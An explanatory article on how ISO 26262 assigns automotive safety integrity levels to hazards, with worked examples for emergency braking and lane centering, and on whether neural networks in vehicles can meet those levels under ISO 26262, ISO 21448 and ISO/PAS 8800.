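# ISO 26262 hazard ratings and integrity levels applied to neural networks in vehicles

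## How does ISO 26262 turn a hazard into a rating from A to D?

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Functional safety means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions in these systems, such as an airbag that fires without a crash or a steering motor that pulls the wrong way. Engineers identify the hazards a malfunction could cause and give each one an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. The level determines how rigorously they must develop the parts involved. Carmakers adopted the scheme for conventional control systems in vehicles with a human driver. Many vehicles now also use neural networks, programs that acquire their behavior from training examples, to recognize road users in camera images or to plan a path. Whether an ASIL can apply to a neural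 network depends first on what the level measures.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the first edition of ISO 26262 in 2011, adapting IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, for cars. The current second edition, *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (ISO, 2018), extended the scope beyond passenger cars to trucks, buses and motorcycles, and added guidance on semiconductors. ISO reviewed the part on software in 2024 and confirmed it unchanged. ISO is preparing a third edition and opened a twelve-week ballot on a draft of the hardware part on October 14, 2026. *Developments in ISO 26262* (Ward, 2024), a presentation by the head of functional safety at the engineering firm HORIBA MIRA, gave the end of 2027 as the likely publication date.

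ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning behavior and excludes a system's nominal performance, a limit that matters a good deal for neural networks. A camera system that works as designed but fails to detect a pedestrian at dusk has a functional insufficiency, which falls under a separate standard, ISO 21448. ISO 26262 is not a law, but it has indirect legal weight. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (Schildbach, 2018) explains that some countries, including Germany, excuse a manufacturer who could not have detected a defect given the current state of technology, and that lawyers largely take ISO 26262 to describe that state.

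### From the item to the safety goal

Engineers determine the rating through a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), which they carry out before they choose any hardware or write any software. They first define the item, which is the vehicle-level function under study, such as automatic emergency braking. The definition covers what the function does, what its limits are and how it interacts with the rest of the vehicle.

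Next they list the ways the item could malfunction. Schildbach mentions brainstorming, records of past quality problems, field studies, and failure mode and effects analysis, in which analysts examine how each function could fail. For emergency braking, the list would include braking without cause, failing to brake, and braking too weakly or too late.

Engineers rate a malfunction only in combination with a driving situation. Each combination that could hurt someone is a hazardous event and gets its own rating. For example, sudden hard braking on a busy highway is rated separately from sudden hard braking in an empty parking lot. The engineers then write one or more safety goals, such as that the vehicle shall not brake hard when nothing is in its path. Each safety goal has the same ASIL as the event it covers, or the highest ASIL among them if it covers several.

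### Severity, exposure and controllability

ISO 26262 bases the rating on three estimates. Severity is the extent of the injury to anyone involved, including people outside the vehicle. Exposure is how often drivers are in the situation. Controllability is the chance that the people involved, including the driver, passengers and bystanders, can still avoid the harm. *Towards increased reliability by objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) reproduces the classes from the 2011 edition. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes survival as probable in severity class S2 and uncertain in S3.

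| Class | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No injuries | Incredible | Controllable in general |
| 1 | Light and moderate injuries | Less than once a year for most drivers | At least 99% of drivers or other road users can usually avoid harm |
| 2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | A few times a year for most drivers | At least 90% can usually avoid harm |
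| 3 | Life-threatening injuries, survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | Once a month or more for an average driver | Fewer than 90% can usually avoid harm |
| 4 | – | On almost every drive | – |

Exposure concerns the driving situation, and neither it nor the other two estimates depends on how often the system fails. The analysts assume that the malfunction has happened and ask how bad that would be, so they can rate an item before anyone has built it.

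A lookup table converts the three classes into a level. Khastgir and colleagues and Abbaspour and colleagues print the same one:

| Severity | Exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E2 | QM | QM | QM |
| S1 | E3 | QM | QM | A |
| S1 | E4 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E1 | QM | QM | QM |
| S2 | E2 | QM | QM | A |
| S2 | E3 | QM | A | B |
| S2 | E4 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E1 | QM | QM | A |
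| S3 | E2 | QM | A | B |
| S3 | E3 | A | B | C |
| S3 | E4 | B | C | D |

QM, which stands for quality management, means that ordinary quality control is enough and ISO 26262 requires no further safety measures. Engineers often list QM as if it were a fifth level, but ISO notes in the 2018 vocabulary that it "is not an ASIL." Half of the 36 combinations come out as QM and only one as D.

Schildbach describes a shortcut in which the engineer adds the three class numbers, provided each is at least 1. A sum of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A, and anything less gives QM. If any class is 0, the event gets no ASIL.

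Adding the classes makes sense because each step up is roughly a tenfold increase. From C1 to C2, the share of people who may fail to avoid the harm rises from 1 percent to 10 percent, and the steps in exposure, from yearly to monthly to daily, are broadly similar in size. Adding classes therefore loosely resembles multiplying probabilities. No such scale relates a broken leg to a death, but the resemblance explains why a change of one class in any column moves the result by one level.

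### A worked example: emergency braking

An emergency braking system might detect an object where there is none and brake hard on a highway with traffic close behind. The ratings here are illustrative, since real ones would depend on the vehicle and the market. A rear-end collision at highway speed can kill, so severity is S3. Many people drive on such roads almost every day, so exposure is E4. Controllability depends mostly on the driver behind, who has to brake or swerve in time, and partly on the driver of the braking car, who may be able to override the system with the accelerator. If at least 90 percent of people would avoid harm, the class is C2, the sum is 9 and the event gets ASIL C. If fewer would, the class is C3 and the event gets ASIL D.

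The difference between C and D therefore depends on one guess about how people will react. Published examples also fall on both sides of this boundary, with Abbaspour and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm rating "some types of unintended braking" ASIL C and certain kinds of unwanted deceleration ASIL D.

If the system misses a real object while a person is driving, the collision could be just as deadly, so severity stays at S3. But the driver is watching the road and can brake, so the failure only takes away a backup. An analyst might reason that situations calling for emergency braking arise a few times a year (E2) and that nearly all drivers cope with them (C1). The sum is 6, which gives QM. Another analyst might count only the moments when the driver has already failed to react. Those are rarer (E1), but nobody can then prevent the crash (C3), and the sum of 7 gives ASIL A. Either way,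 the missed object ranks well below the phantom one, though this reasoning holds only while a person is driving.

The same neural network, which finds objects in the camera images, can cause both errors. Engineers break each safety goal into functional requirements, then into technical ones, and then assign these to hardware and software. At every step, a requirement inherits the highest ASIL among the goals or requirements it comes from. In the example, the network inherits a requirement not to report absent objects, at ASIL C, and a requirement to report present ones, at QM or ASIL A. A software component takes the highest level among the requirements it implements, so the whole network falls under ASIL C unless the designers share the ASIL C requirement with another element, which the standard calls ASIL decomposition.

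With ordinary software, developers can often keep the stricter level from applying to other programs. Schildbach writes that programs sharing a control unit must all meet the highest level on it unless the developers establish freedom from interference by putting them in separate partitions. Hardware then protects the memory of each partition, a watchdog enforces the timing, and checks on messages between control units catch corrupted data. A single network cannot be partitioned this way, because the same weights (the numbers fixed in training) produce both the false detections and the correct ones. The two requirements also conflict. If engineers lower the confidence at which the network reports an object, it misses fewer pedestrians but reports more that are not there.

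### What the level requires

Once an element has an ASIL, its developers have two kinds of obligation, because malfunctions have two kinds of root cause. A random hardware failure is a physical breakdown, such as a cracked solder joint or a memory cell that flips. Engineers cannot predict when one will happen, but they can estimate how often they occur. A systematic fault is a mistake in specification, design or production, and its effects recur whenever the same conditions do. Software faults are systematic, since software does not wear out. A program with a wrong sign in one formula gives the wrong answer every time that formula runs.

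The standard addresses systematic faults with development methods graded by level. Khastgir and colleagues reproduce the 2011 edition's list for testing software units. Tests against the requirements and tests of the interfaces are "highly recommended" at all four levels. Tests of resource use and fault injection, in which testers deliberately corrupt values to see how the software responds, are recommended from A to C and highly recommended at D. Comparing the finished code with its design model, which Khastgir and colleagues say adds considerable cost, becomes highly recommended at C. The list sets no maximum error rate for the software. Schildbach explains that this is because testers cannot test software as exhaustively as hardware, so engineers widely regard the development process as the most important factor in software quality.

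Random hardware failures do have numerical targets. Infineon, a German chipmaker, reproduces the targets from the standard's 2018 hardware part. The single-point fault metric covers faults that could violate a safety goal on their own. It is the share of the relevant failure rate that the design catches or makes harmless, and the target is at least 90 percent for ASIL B, 97 percent for C and 99 percent for D. A similar metric covers latent faults, which stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous, and its targets start at 60 percent. The tables present these figures as a "possible source" for a project's own targets, which leaves some room to depart from them.

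The best-known limits apply to the probabilistic metric for random hardware failures (PMHF), which *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF) in the New Version* (2018) describes as an average probability of failure per hour over the operational lifetime of the item. Schildbach, working from the first edition, gives the limits as 10 FIT for ASIL D and 100 FIT for C and B, where one FIT (failure in time) is one failure in a billion hours. The ASIL D limit is therefore one failure in a hundred million hours, or 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour. Engineers divide the limit among the hardware behind a safety goal, so if the control unit accounts for 3 of the 10 FIT, the rest may account for 7. At the ASIL D limit, a million cars that each drive 300 hours a year would have about three such failures a year in total. The 2018 edition also allows developers to evaluate each possible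 cause of a violation separately instead of computing the total.

None of these numbers applies to software. The limit of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour covers failures in the chips, sensors and wiring, and it would be the same if the software on those chips recognized pedestrians badly. Some web summaries present it as the error rate of anything that meets ASIL D, so a reader could conclude that an ASIL D object detector errs less than once in a hundred million hours. The standard does not require such a result or provide a way to demonstrate it. Ward complains more generally that people use the term ASIL too readily and without proper context.

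Observed incident rates can count for software only through the proven-in-use argument, which lets a developer skip much of the prescribed process for a component with a good enough record in the field. For ASIL D, Schildbach puts the threshold at 1 FIT, or one incident per billion hours. He treats the proven-in-use argument as an exceptional case.

### How far analysts agree

The rating depends on three estimates, so it matters whether different people would make the same ones. Khastgir and colleagues tested this with twelve practitioners from Europe and North America, eight of them functional safety specialists who had taken part in international committee discussions on ISO 26262. The participants worked in three groups on a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h, no steering wheel and an emergency stop button. They rated two events, the pod driving into a pedestrian or cyclist and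 the pod braking unintentionally.

In the first round the groups gave three different levels for each event, ranging from A to C for the collision with a pedestrian and from QM to B for the unintended braking. The researchers then reshuffled the groups and had them rate the events again. This time two groups rated the pedestrian collision C, which requires some of the strictest measures in the standard, while the third rated it QM, which requires none.

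Before the third round, the researchers gave the groups rules for deriving severity and controllability from quantities such as speed, distance and time to collision. The groups still assigned three different levels to each event. They did not agree on a level until the fourth round, when they all rated the unintended braking ASIL A, although one group had rated its severity S2 and the others S1. The researchers had written no rules for exposure because they expected everyone to choose E4, but the ratings varied widely.

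A study of twelve people and one unusual vehicle cannot show how large the disagreement is across the industry. The participants also knew less about the pod than a real project team would, and some asked for more information. But they were experienced and all used the same table, and the reasons they gave for disagreeing would apply to most projects. These were differences in training, in assumptions about the system, and in what counts as severe or frequent in different countries. Khastgir and colleagues also note that higher levels cost more to meet, which gives companies a standing reason to prefer lower ones.

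Rules could make analysts' ratings more consistent without making them correct. Several rows of the workshop's rule-set rate a pod travelling below 11 km/h as harder to control than one at 11 to 16 km/h, all else being equal, and participants were told not to question the rules. Khastgir and colleagues left the validity of the rules to later work.

Inconsistency also arises within a single vehicle program because engineers usually run a separate HARA for each system or feature. *Unique methodology to cluster and reuse the "Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment"* (2026) describes how this leads to several analyses of the same function, with different risk ratings and sometimes conflicting safety goals.

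The industry's main remedy is J2980, *Considerations for ISO 26262 ASIL Hazard Classification* (2023), a guide from the engineers' association SAE International. It offers a method and a set of example ratings that analysts can compare with their own. The guide covers only collisions caused by systems that control the vehicle's motion, which the committee prioritized because their hazards tend to receive the highest levels. Phantom braking falls within that scope. The first version, issued in 2015, contained guidance on severity and worked examples for steering and propulsion. Khastgir and colleagues found that version thin because it had only one table, which related severity to speed and type of collision, and no guidance on exposure or on controllability, which decides between C and D in the braking example.

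## How are functions that use AI rated, and what does the rating miss?

A HARA rates what the vehicle does, regardless of the technology. A steering function has the same safety goal whether a neural network or a hand-written program finds the lane markings, and either one inherits the same ASIL. AI changes the rating indirectly, by letting carmakers give the vehicle tasks that drivers used to do. A driver who does less of the driving is less able to step in when something fails, so controllability moves toward C3 and the ASIL tends to rise.

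### A public example: lane centering

*Functional Safety Assessment of an Automated Lane Centering System* (Becker, Yount and colleagues, 2018) rates the same function at every level of automation. The Volpe Center, a US government research center, carried out the analysis for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In the generic system it studied, sensors detect the lane markings, and a control module compares the car's position with its intended path and requests a correction from the steering or the brakes. The analysts set the integrity requirements "independent of implementation variations," so the ratings do not depend on whether a neural network reads the markings.

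SAE International defines the automation levels. At Level 1 the system assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both. The driver must watch the road at both levels. At Level 3 the driver may stop watching but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle drives itself under certain conditions, and a Level 5 vehicle under all conditions.

Becker and colleagues looked for hazards in two ways. In a hazard and operability study, they listed 24 functions of the system and applied seven guidewords to each, such as "more than intended" and "incorrect direction." For example, applying "incorrect direction" to the steering-correction calculation gives a system that steers left when it should steer right. They identified 153 malfunctions this way, 113 of which could lead to a hazard. They also used systems-theoretic process analysis, treating the driver and the electronics as controllers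 and looking for commands that would be unsafe in a particular context. They found 48, including one in which the system switches itself off while the driver is not paying attention. They merged the results into five hazards and wrote one safety goal for each.

They then rated every hazard in 48 driving situations, which combined speed, road type, the presence of pedestrians and whether the driver was maneuvering. Each hazard was assigned the highest ASIL it received in any situation. They rated Level 2 twice, once with an attentive driver and once with an inattentive one, because drivers had reportedly misused such systems. One study they cite found that a disengaged driver may take about 0.7 seconds to steer after a warning, while others suggest that the driver's attention takes around 10 seconds to return to the road.

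| Safety goal | Level 1 | Level 2, driver engaged | Level 2, driver not engaged | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent too little steering that lets the car leave its lane | B | B | D | D | D | D |
| Prevent too much steering that takes the car out of its lane | D | D | D | D | D | D |
| Prevent unexpected loss of lane centering | B | B | D | D | D | D |
| Ensure a proper handover between driver and system | B | B | D | D | D* | D* |
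| Ensure coordination with other vehicle systems | B | B | D | D | D | D |

\* Applies only if a person in the vehicle can take control.

The appendices, which NHTSA published separately, contain the ratings for individual situations. In one, a car traveling at 100 to 130 km/h on a divided highway could hit a rigid obstacle beside the road, with severity rated S3 and exposure E4. If a Level 1 system steers too little, the analysts assume the driver can easily correct the drift (C1), which gives ASIL B. With an inattentive driver at Level 2, the same drift is rated C3, which gives ASIL D.

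Too much steering is rated C3 even at Level 1, presumably because a sudden swerve leaves even an attentive driver little time to react. The analysts also assumed no limit on how hard the system could turn the wheel. Some designs cap the steering torque, for instance at 3 newton-meters, so that the driver can overpower the system, and a HARA for such a design might result in a lower integrity level.

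The individual ratings are not always consistent. For excessive steering at Level 1, a low-speed collision with a pedestrian is rated S3 on a local road but S1 on an undivided arterial highway. This does not affect the table above, because only the highest rating counts.

The D ratings for Levels 4 and 5 depend on Becker and colleagues' assumption that controllability is C3 in every situation. They made this assumption because they found no clear guidance in ISO 26262 on controllability in automated vehicles, some of which have no steering wheel or pedals. They also gave no credit for other vehicle systems that might catch the failure, since no rule requires a vehicle to have them. With controllability fixed at C3, the ASIL depends only on severity and exposure.

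The same change raises the rating for the missed object in the emergency braking example, which was rated QM or ASIL A with a person driving. A driverless car has to detect objects on every trip (E4), and no driver can brake if it misses one (C3), so a potentially fatal miss is rated ASIL D.

### Failures without a fault

An ASIL D for lane keeping does not cover every way of leaving the lane. Becker and colleagues excluded failures of the sensors or their algorithms that were not caused by an electronic malfunction, such as perception failures and poor lighting. This exclusion follows from the scope of ISO 26262. The HARA covers a car that drifts out of its lane because a broken connection corrupts the camera signal, but not one that drifts because the network misreads the markings in low sun while the camera is working.

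The misread markings, like a pedestrian whom a working camera misses at dusk, fall under ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The standard defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency can lie in the specification, for example if nobody considered that a person might be lying on the road, or in performance, for example if a network fails to recognize a person half hidden behind an umbrella. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse, such as a driver who stops watching the road at Level 2.

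ISO 21448 evaluates a hazard by its severity and controllability but assigns no ASIL. As Abbaspour and colleagues apply the standard, a hazard requires a residual risk assessment if both classes are above 0. (Elsewhere in the paper they write that one class above 0 is enough, but a hazard that injures nobody, or that people can generally control, would hardly need the assessment.) Developers compare the remaining risk with an acceptance criterion and, if it is too high, add safety measures and assess it again.

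The standard allows several principles for setting the criterion. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) explains that a positive risk balance requires an automated vehicle to cause fewer injuries and deaths than a state-of-the-art vehicle with a human driver. The French principle GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") compares a new system with existing ones. Developers can also aim for a risk that is as low as reasonably practicable, or tie the limit to the lowest natural death rate of any age group.

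They then turn the criterion into measurable targets for simulations, test tracks and public roads. Abbaspour and colleagues give the example of at most one undesired event per million kilometers. Such a target applies to a neural network's output in a way that no ASIL does, because it limits the rate of harmful events whether or not anything was broken.

### A QM rating with a remaining hazard

Abbaspour and colleagues argue that a component with a QM rating can still need further safety analysis, although engineers sometimes assume it doesn't. They give the example of hands-off driving, a Level 2 feature that lets the driver let go of the wheel on certain roads, such as divided highways with clear markings. Perception software, which often relies on neural networks, checks whether the car is on a suitable road.

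In the scenario, the car is on a road that looks like a motorway and runs close to one. The software wrongly locates the car on the motorway and offers the feature, and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path, leaves its lane and hits a vehicle or another object.

The HARA for unintended activation gives S2, E2 and C2, which the ASIL table converts to QM. With the same severity and controllability, a higher exposure class would raise the rating to ASIL A (for E3) or ASIL B (for E4). An analyst could argue for E4, since many commuters drive beside a motorway every day.

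The paper itself gives a weaker reason, that the hazard is not safety-relevant because the driver is responsible for activating the feature only where it is allowed. But the driver is responding to an offer from the car, and the paper notes that drivers may not know which conditions the feature requires.

The SOTIF analysis of the scenario again gives S2 and C2, so ISO 21448 requires a residual risk assessment. For their example, Abbaspour and colleagues assumed, without measuring the risk, that it exceeded the acceptance criterion. They then derived a requirement that the system use several kinds of sensor to confirm where the car is. The example shows how a hazard can remain after a QM rating, but not how often it would cause harm.

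They also propose more specific requirements for the perception software, following ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 specification on AI in road vehicles. The software must classify the road correctly at least 99 percent of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours of driving, and compute a confidence score at least five times a second. The first two requirements are hard to reconcile, because 99 percent accuracy would allow 180 errors an hour if each score counted as a classification. Even the limit of one error in ten hours is far looser than the target of one undesired event per million kilometers. At 100 km/h, it allows one error per thousand kilometers, so to meet the target, at most one error in a thousand could lead to an undesired event. They offer the requirements only as a proof of concept.

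Their general argument about QM contains a mistake, though its conclusion still holds. They correctly observe that a hazard with severity and controllability both at class 1 is always QM, whatever the exposure. They then extend this to hazards where only one of the two is at class 1, which is wrong under the ASIL table. S3 with E4 and C1 gives ASIL B, the rating of the drifting car at Level 1 in the Volpe analysis. S1 with E4 and C3 also gives ASIL B. The hands-off example does not fit the argument either, since its severity and controllability are both class 2 and it is QM only because of low exposure.

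The table supports their conclusion more directly. All 18 combinations rated QM have severity and controllability of at least 1, so each would require a residual risk assessment if a functional insufficiency caused the same event. A QM rating therefore never justifies skipping the SOTIF analysis. Nine of the 18 combinations involve severe or fatal injuries.

### Frequencies in place of levels

For automated driving, some engineers want to replace the separate ratings with limits on how often harm may occur. Warg, Johansson and colleagues, from research institutes and companies including Volvo and the driving-software developer Zenuity, proposed this in *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (2020). They argue that a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) does not suit a vehicle that makes its own driving decisions.

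Analysts cannot list every situation an automated vehicle might meet, so they cannot show that their safety goals are complete. Exposure also depends on the vehicle's own decisions, as well as on the road and its users, because the vehicle can slow down near parked cars or avoid a difficult junction. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) likewise notes that exposure cannot be independent of the automated system. Exposure to conditions such as snow also varies with time and place, but a hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) assigns a single exposure class in advance.

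The hazards are also harder to define. If a fault limits the brakes to a deceleration of 4 m/s², a human driver who expects stronger braking may hit someone. An automated vehicle that knows about the fault can drive more slowly and keep a longer distance, so the same fault is not necessarily dangerous.

Warg and colleagues would begin with a norm that sets a maximum frequency for each class of consequence, such as light injuries, severe injuries and deaths. Developers then divide all possible incidents into types that do not overlap, and each type becomes a safety goal with its own maximum frequency. For every class of consequence, the contributions of all the incident types must add up to less than the limit:

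f<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>n</sub> < f<sub>acceptable</sub>

One type of incident is a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist at less than 10 km/h. In one illustration, 70 percent of these collisions cause light injuries and 30 percent cause moderate ones. Suppose that, per billion hours, the safety goal allows 30 such collisions and the norm allows 20 moderate injuries. The collisions would cause 9 moderate injuries, leaving 11 for all other types of incident.

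*A Formal-Methods Approach to Provide Evidence in Automated-Driving Safety Cases* (2022) derives a requirement for a single encounter from such a limit. If the norm allows one collision in 100 million hours and the vehicle encounters a pedestrian every 10 hours on average, the probability of a collision per encounter may be at most 10 divided by 100 million, or one in ten million. *A Methodology for Runtime Assessment of the Quantitative Risk Norm for ADSs* (Gyllenhammar, de Campos and colleagues) proposes that the vehicle assess whether it meets the norm while driving and adjust its caution accordingly.

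For neural networks, the main attraction is that one budget covers every cause. Hitting a pedestrian because the network failed to recognize them counts against the same limit as hitting one because a chip failed. Warg and colleagues would therefore replace the hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA) of ISO 26262 and its counterpart in ISO 21448 with a single analysis. They argue that developers can specify an automated vehicle as one that drives safely from A to B, which makes any unsafe behavior a deviation from the specification. But someone still has to work out what safe driving means when a pedestrian steps out in front of the car and a truck is close behind.

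The proposal also requires a company to write down how many people its vehicles may injure or kill per hour of operation. Warg and colleagues concede that this may seem controversial, but argue that the existing integrity levels contain the same judgment less visibly. Civil aviation already has quantitative safety targets for serious failures. The proposal does not set the limits, which Warg and colleagues leave to society and the state of the art.

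A total can also hide who bears the risk. Warg and colleagues point out that a low limit on deaths would hardly be acceptable if all the victims were children because the system was worse at avoiding them. Philip Koopman and William Widen discuss such legal, ethical and equity questions in "Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety," published in a journal of the safety engineers' association SCSC. Separate limits for particular groups would help only if the perception system can tell the groups apart.

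The most serious practical difficulty is proving that dangerous events are rare enough. To show with 95 percent confidence that a vehicle causes fewer than one event per million kilometers, testers need about 3 million kilometers without an event. For one per billion kilometers, they need about 3 billion, and a change to the software may force them to start again. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) concludes that road-testing targets for higher automation would not be feasible if developers derived them as they do for Level 2. The same difficulty affects the acceptance criteria in ISO 21448. Warg and colleagues would still accept evidence of a rigorous development process, but they give no method for converting that evidence into a frequency.

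## Can a neural network itself meet an integrity level?

When a company describes an AI product for cars as "ASIL D," the rating may apply to the chip, the software that runs the network, or the network's outputs. Engineers have established ways to meet ASIL D for chips and conventional software, but not for the outputs, which determine whether the car brakes for a pedestrian.

An integrity level for a chip means that the chip meets the hardware targets and its designers followed the prescribed process. A manufacturer can get the chip certified before any customer loads a network onto it, so the certificate cannot cover a particular network's outputs.

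Running a network also takes ordinary code, including an operating system, drivers and a library that multiplies the inputs by the weights. Programmers write this code from a specification and can apply the methods of ISO 26262 to it at any integrity level. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) treat a random change to a network connection while the car is driving as a conventional fault in this code.

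If the chip and code work correctly, the vehicle computes exactly the output that the network's weights define, but that output can still be wrong.

### Methods written for programs

Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, assumes that developers start from complete requirements, refine them into a design and then into code, and check each step against the one before. Salay and colleagues, at the University of Waterloo, argue that a trained component does not follow this process because its developers use a training set in place of a specification.

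A specification applies to every possible input, while a training set contains only a sample of them. The sample may include few of the most dangerous situations, because these are rare. Checking the network against its training set also proves little, since training fitted the network to that set.

Developers can require a network to identify pedestrians, but they cannot fully specify what makes something in an image a pedestrian. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives two partial rules. An object with a head, a torso, two arms and two legs in a standing posture is very probably a pedestrian, but this rule leaves out people in wheelchairs. An object 8 feet tall or more is very probably not a pedestrian, but most shorter objects are not pedestrians either.

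The 2017 paper also examined the individual techniques in Part 6 of the first edition. It counted 75, of which 34 apply to single software units and the rest to the architecture that connects them. It sorted the 34 by whether developers could use them on a trained model directly, after adaptation, or not at all.

Testing at the boundaries of the input range works directly because the tester does not need to look inside the component. Fault injection also works, since testers can break links in the network or change its weights. A walk-through, in which reviewers read the code step by step, would need adaptation because people cannot read a network's weights that way. About 40 percent of the techniques have no meaning for a trained model, including the rule against using a variable name for more than one purpose.

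The count alone does not show that networks are unsafe, since a rule about variable names, for example, prevents confusion that cannot arise in a network. The more serious finding is that most of the highly recommended techniques that carry over directly belong to the lower ASILs. The count also applies only if developers limit machine learning to single units. A network that converts camera images directly into steering commands has no separate units for lane detection and path planning, and Salay and colleagues recommended that ISO 26262 not encourage such designs.

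### Adapting the methods

In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki reviewed each requirement in Part 6 again and proposed changes. They list 83 methods instead of 75. The difference is probably the eight coding guidelines, since the methods for single units still add up to 34.

They also estimated how much of the standard depends on having a specification and on being able to interpret the implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it and averaged the results over the four ASILs. Without a specification, about half of the verification and testing methods remain usable, even if people can interpret the implementation. If there is a specification but nobody can interpret the implementation, 97 percent of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26 percent of the verification methods do.

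A network that recognizes pedestrians usually has both problems. The paper gives no score for that combination, but a method that works under both conditions must also work under each one separately. So at most 26 percent of verification and 52 percent of testing could remain usable without adaptation.

Their first new requirement is that developers must program any function they can specify completely, rather than use machine learning. Detecting any obstacle within 10 meters using radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, might qualify, but detecting pedestrians would not. Where developers need machine learning, they would write the strongest partial specification they can and a separate specification for the data. They would also choose the most interpretable type of model that can do the job, and check whether it passed each test for the right reason.

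These changes give developers tasks at every stage, but they do not establish that the resulting network meets an ASIL. ISO 26262 assumes that sufficiently rigorous development makes the remaining risk acceptable, and engineers have long experience of applying that principle to programs. Salay and Czarnecki describe development practice for machine learning as immature and say that many of their own requirements are still being actively researched. They also write that the ASIL helps determine the highest acceptable error rate for a network, but ISO 26262 has no table for converting an ASIL into an error rate.

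### Charging errors to the failure budget

If the development process cannot show that a neural network meets an integrity level, developers might measure the network's errors and compare them with a numerical limit. Braband and Schäbe (2020), in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence*, propose this for safety-related systems in general. Jens Braband works at the rail manufacturer Siemens Mobility and Hendrik Schäbe at the certifier TÜV Rheinland. They use the safety integrity levels (SILs) of IEC 61508, the parent standard of ISO 26262. These levels run from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest.

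One argument is that machine learning is a form of statistics, comparable to fitting a line through points, so a trained model has a probability of error even when its software runs correctly. On this view, developers should set aside part of the allowance for dangerous random failures to cover the model's mistakes.

Their example is a system that sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single measurement. At SIL 1, the system may fail on at most 10 percent of demands. They give half of this to the hardware and half to the model. The model's 0.05 must cover α, the probability of a dangerous misclassification, and γ, which allows for the chance that the training sample gave a misleading picture of the objects:

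0.05 = α + 2γ

With γ at 0.0125, α may be at most 0.025. The calculation works because Braband and Schäbe assume that the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution. No such formula describes street scenes, and they call their example academic. They leave it as a research challenge to make a safety argument for a classifier of two-dimensional points with an unknown distribution.

ISO 26262 limits failure rates only for hardware, so it has no allowance that developers could divide in this way. A network with fixed weights normally gives the same answer for the same image, so its errors recur under the same conditions, as systematic faults do. Chance affects which images the network receives on the road, just as it affects whether an ordinary program receives an input that triggers a bug.

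Salay and Czarnecki explain why the standard treats hardware and software differently. Engineers accept a very low rate of hardware failures because they cannot eliminate them, but they can eliminate every software error on an input they know about. Each failed test is therefore serious under Part 6 at every ASIL, whereas neural network developers normally expect some failures on the test set.

The proposal would thus require a change to ISO 26262, and the resulting limit would be very strict. Suppose the network were allowed half of the ASIL D failure rate, or 5 × 10<sup>-9</sup> dangerous failures per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour. If every misread image counted as a dangerous failure, the network could misread only one in about 7 trillion. Most single misread images cause no harm, so the network could be allowed to misread more, but developers would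 have to show how misread images lead to dangerous behavior.

### How much testing would be enough?

Testers could instead measure dangerous failures of the whole function on the road. If these occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e<sup>-λT</sup>. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below λ, testers need this probability to be no more than 5 percent, which requires λT to be about 3. For a rate of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour:

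T ≈ 3 / 10<sup>-8</sup> = 3 × 10<sup>8</sup> hours

Braband and Schäbe give the same figure, 300 million failure-free hours, for a SIL 4 system that relies on its record in use. They note that such totals are hard to reach in practice. A thousand test cars driving day and night would need 34 years. A million customers' cars, each driven 300 hours a year, would need one year, but the public would be exposed to the risk before the total was reached. A single dangerous failure would raise the required total to about 470 million hours.

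The result would apply only to the version tested and to similar driving conditions. Salay and colleagues point out that retraining on slightly different data can change a network's internal structure arbitrarily, which makes an earlier assessment hard to reuse. In *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025) expect the time between software changes to shrink from years to months or even weeks as companies adopt machine learning.

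Road testing can still reveal failures and support claims about less strict failure-rate limits, but it cannot by itself show that a frequently updated network meets a limit of 10<sup>-8</sup> per hour.

### New levels or a safety argument

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Simon Diemert and colleagues, 2023) proposes levels for AI that combine the ordinary integrity level with the complexity of the task, judged by how varied the inputs are and how non-deterministic the output is. The resulting level guides the choice of development and verification measures. This would distinguish a network that reads one type of sign from one that plans a path through a busy junction, even if both inherited the same ASIL. But the new level would still prescribe effort, and someone would have to show that the effort leads to sufficiently few errors.

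ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), leaves hazard and risk analysis to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, so an AI component receives its ASIL in the same way as any other component.

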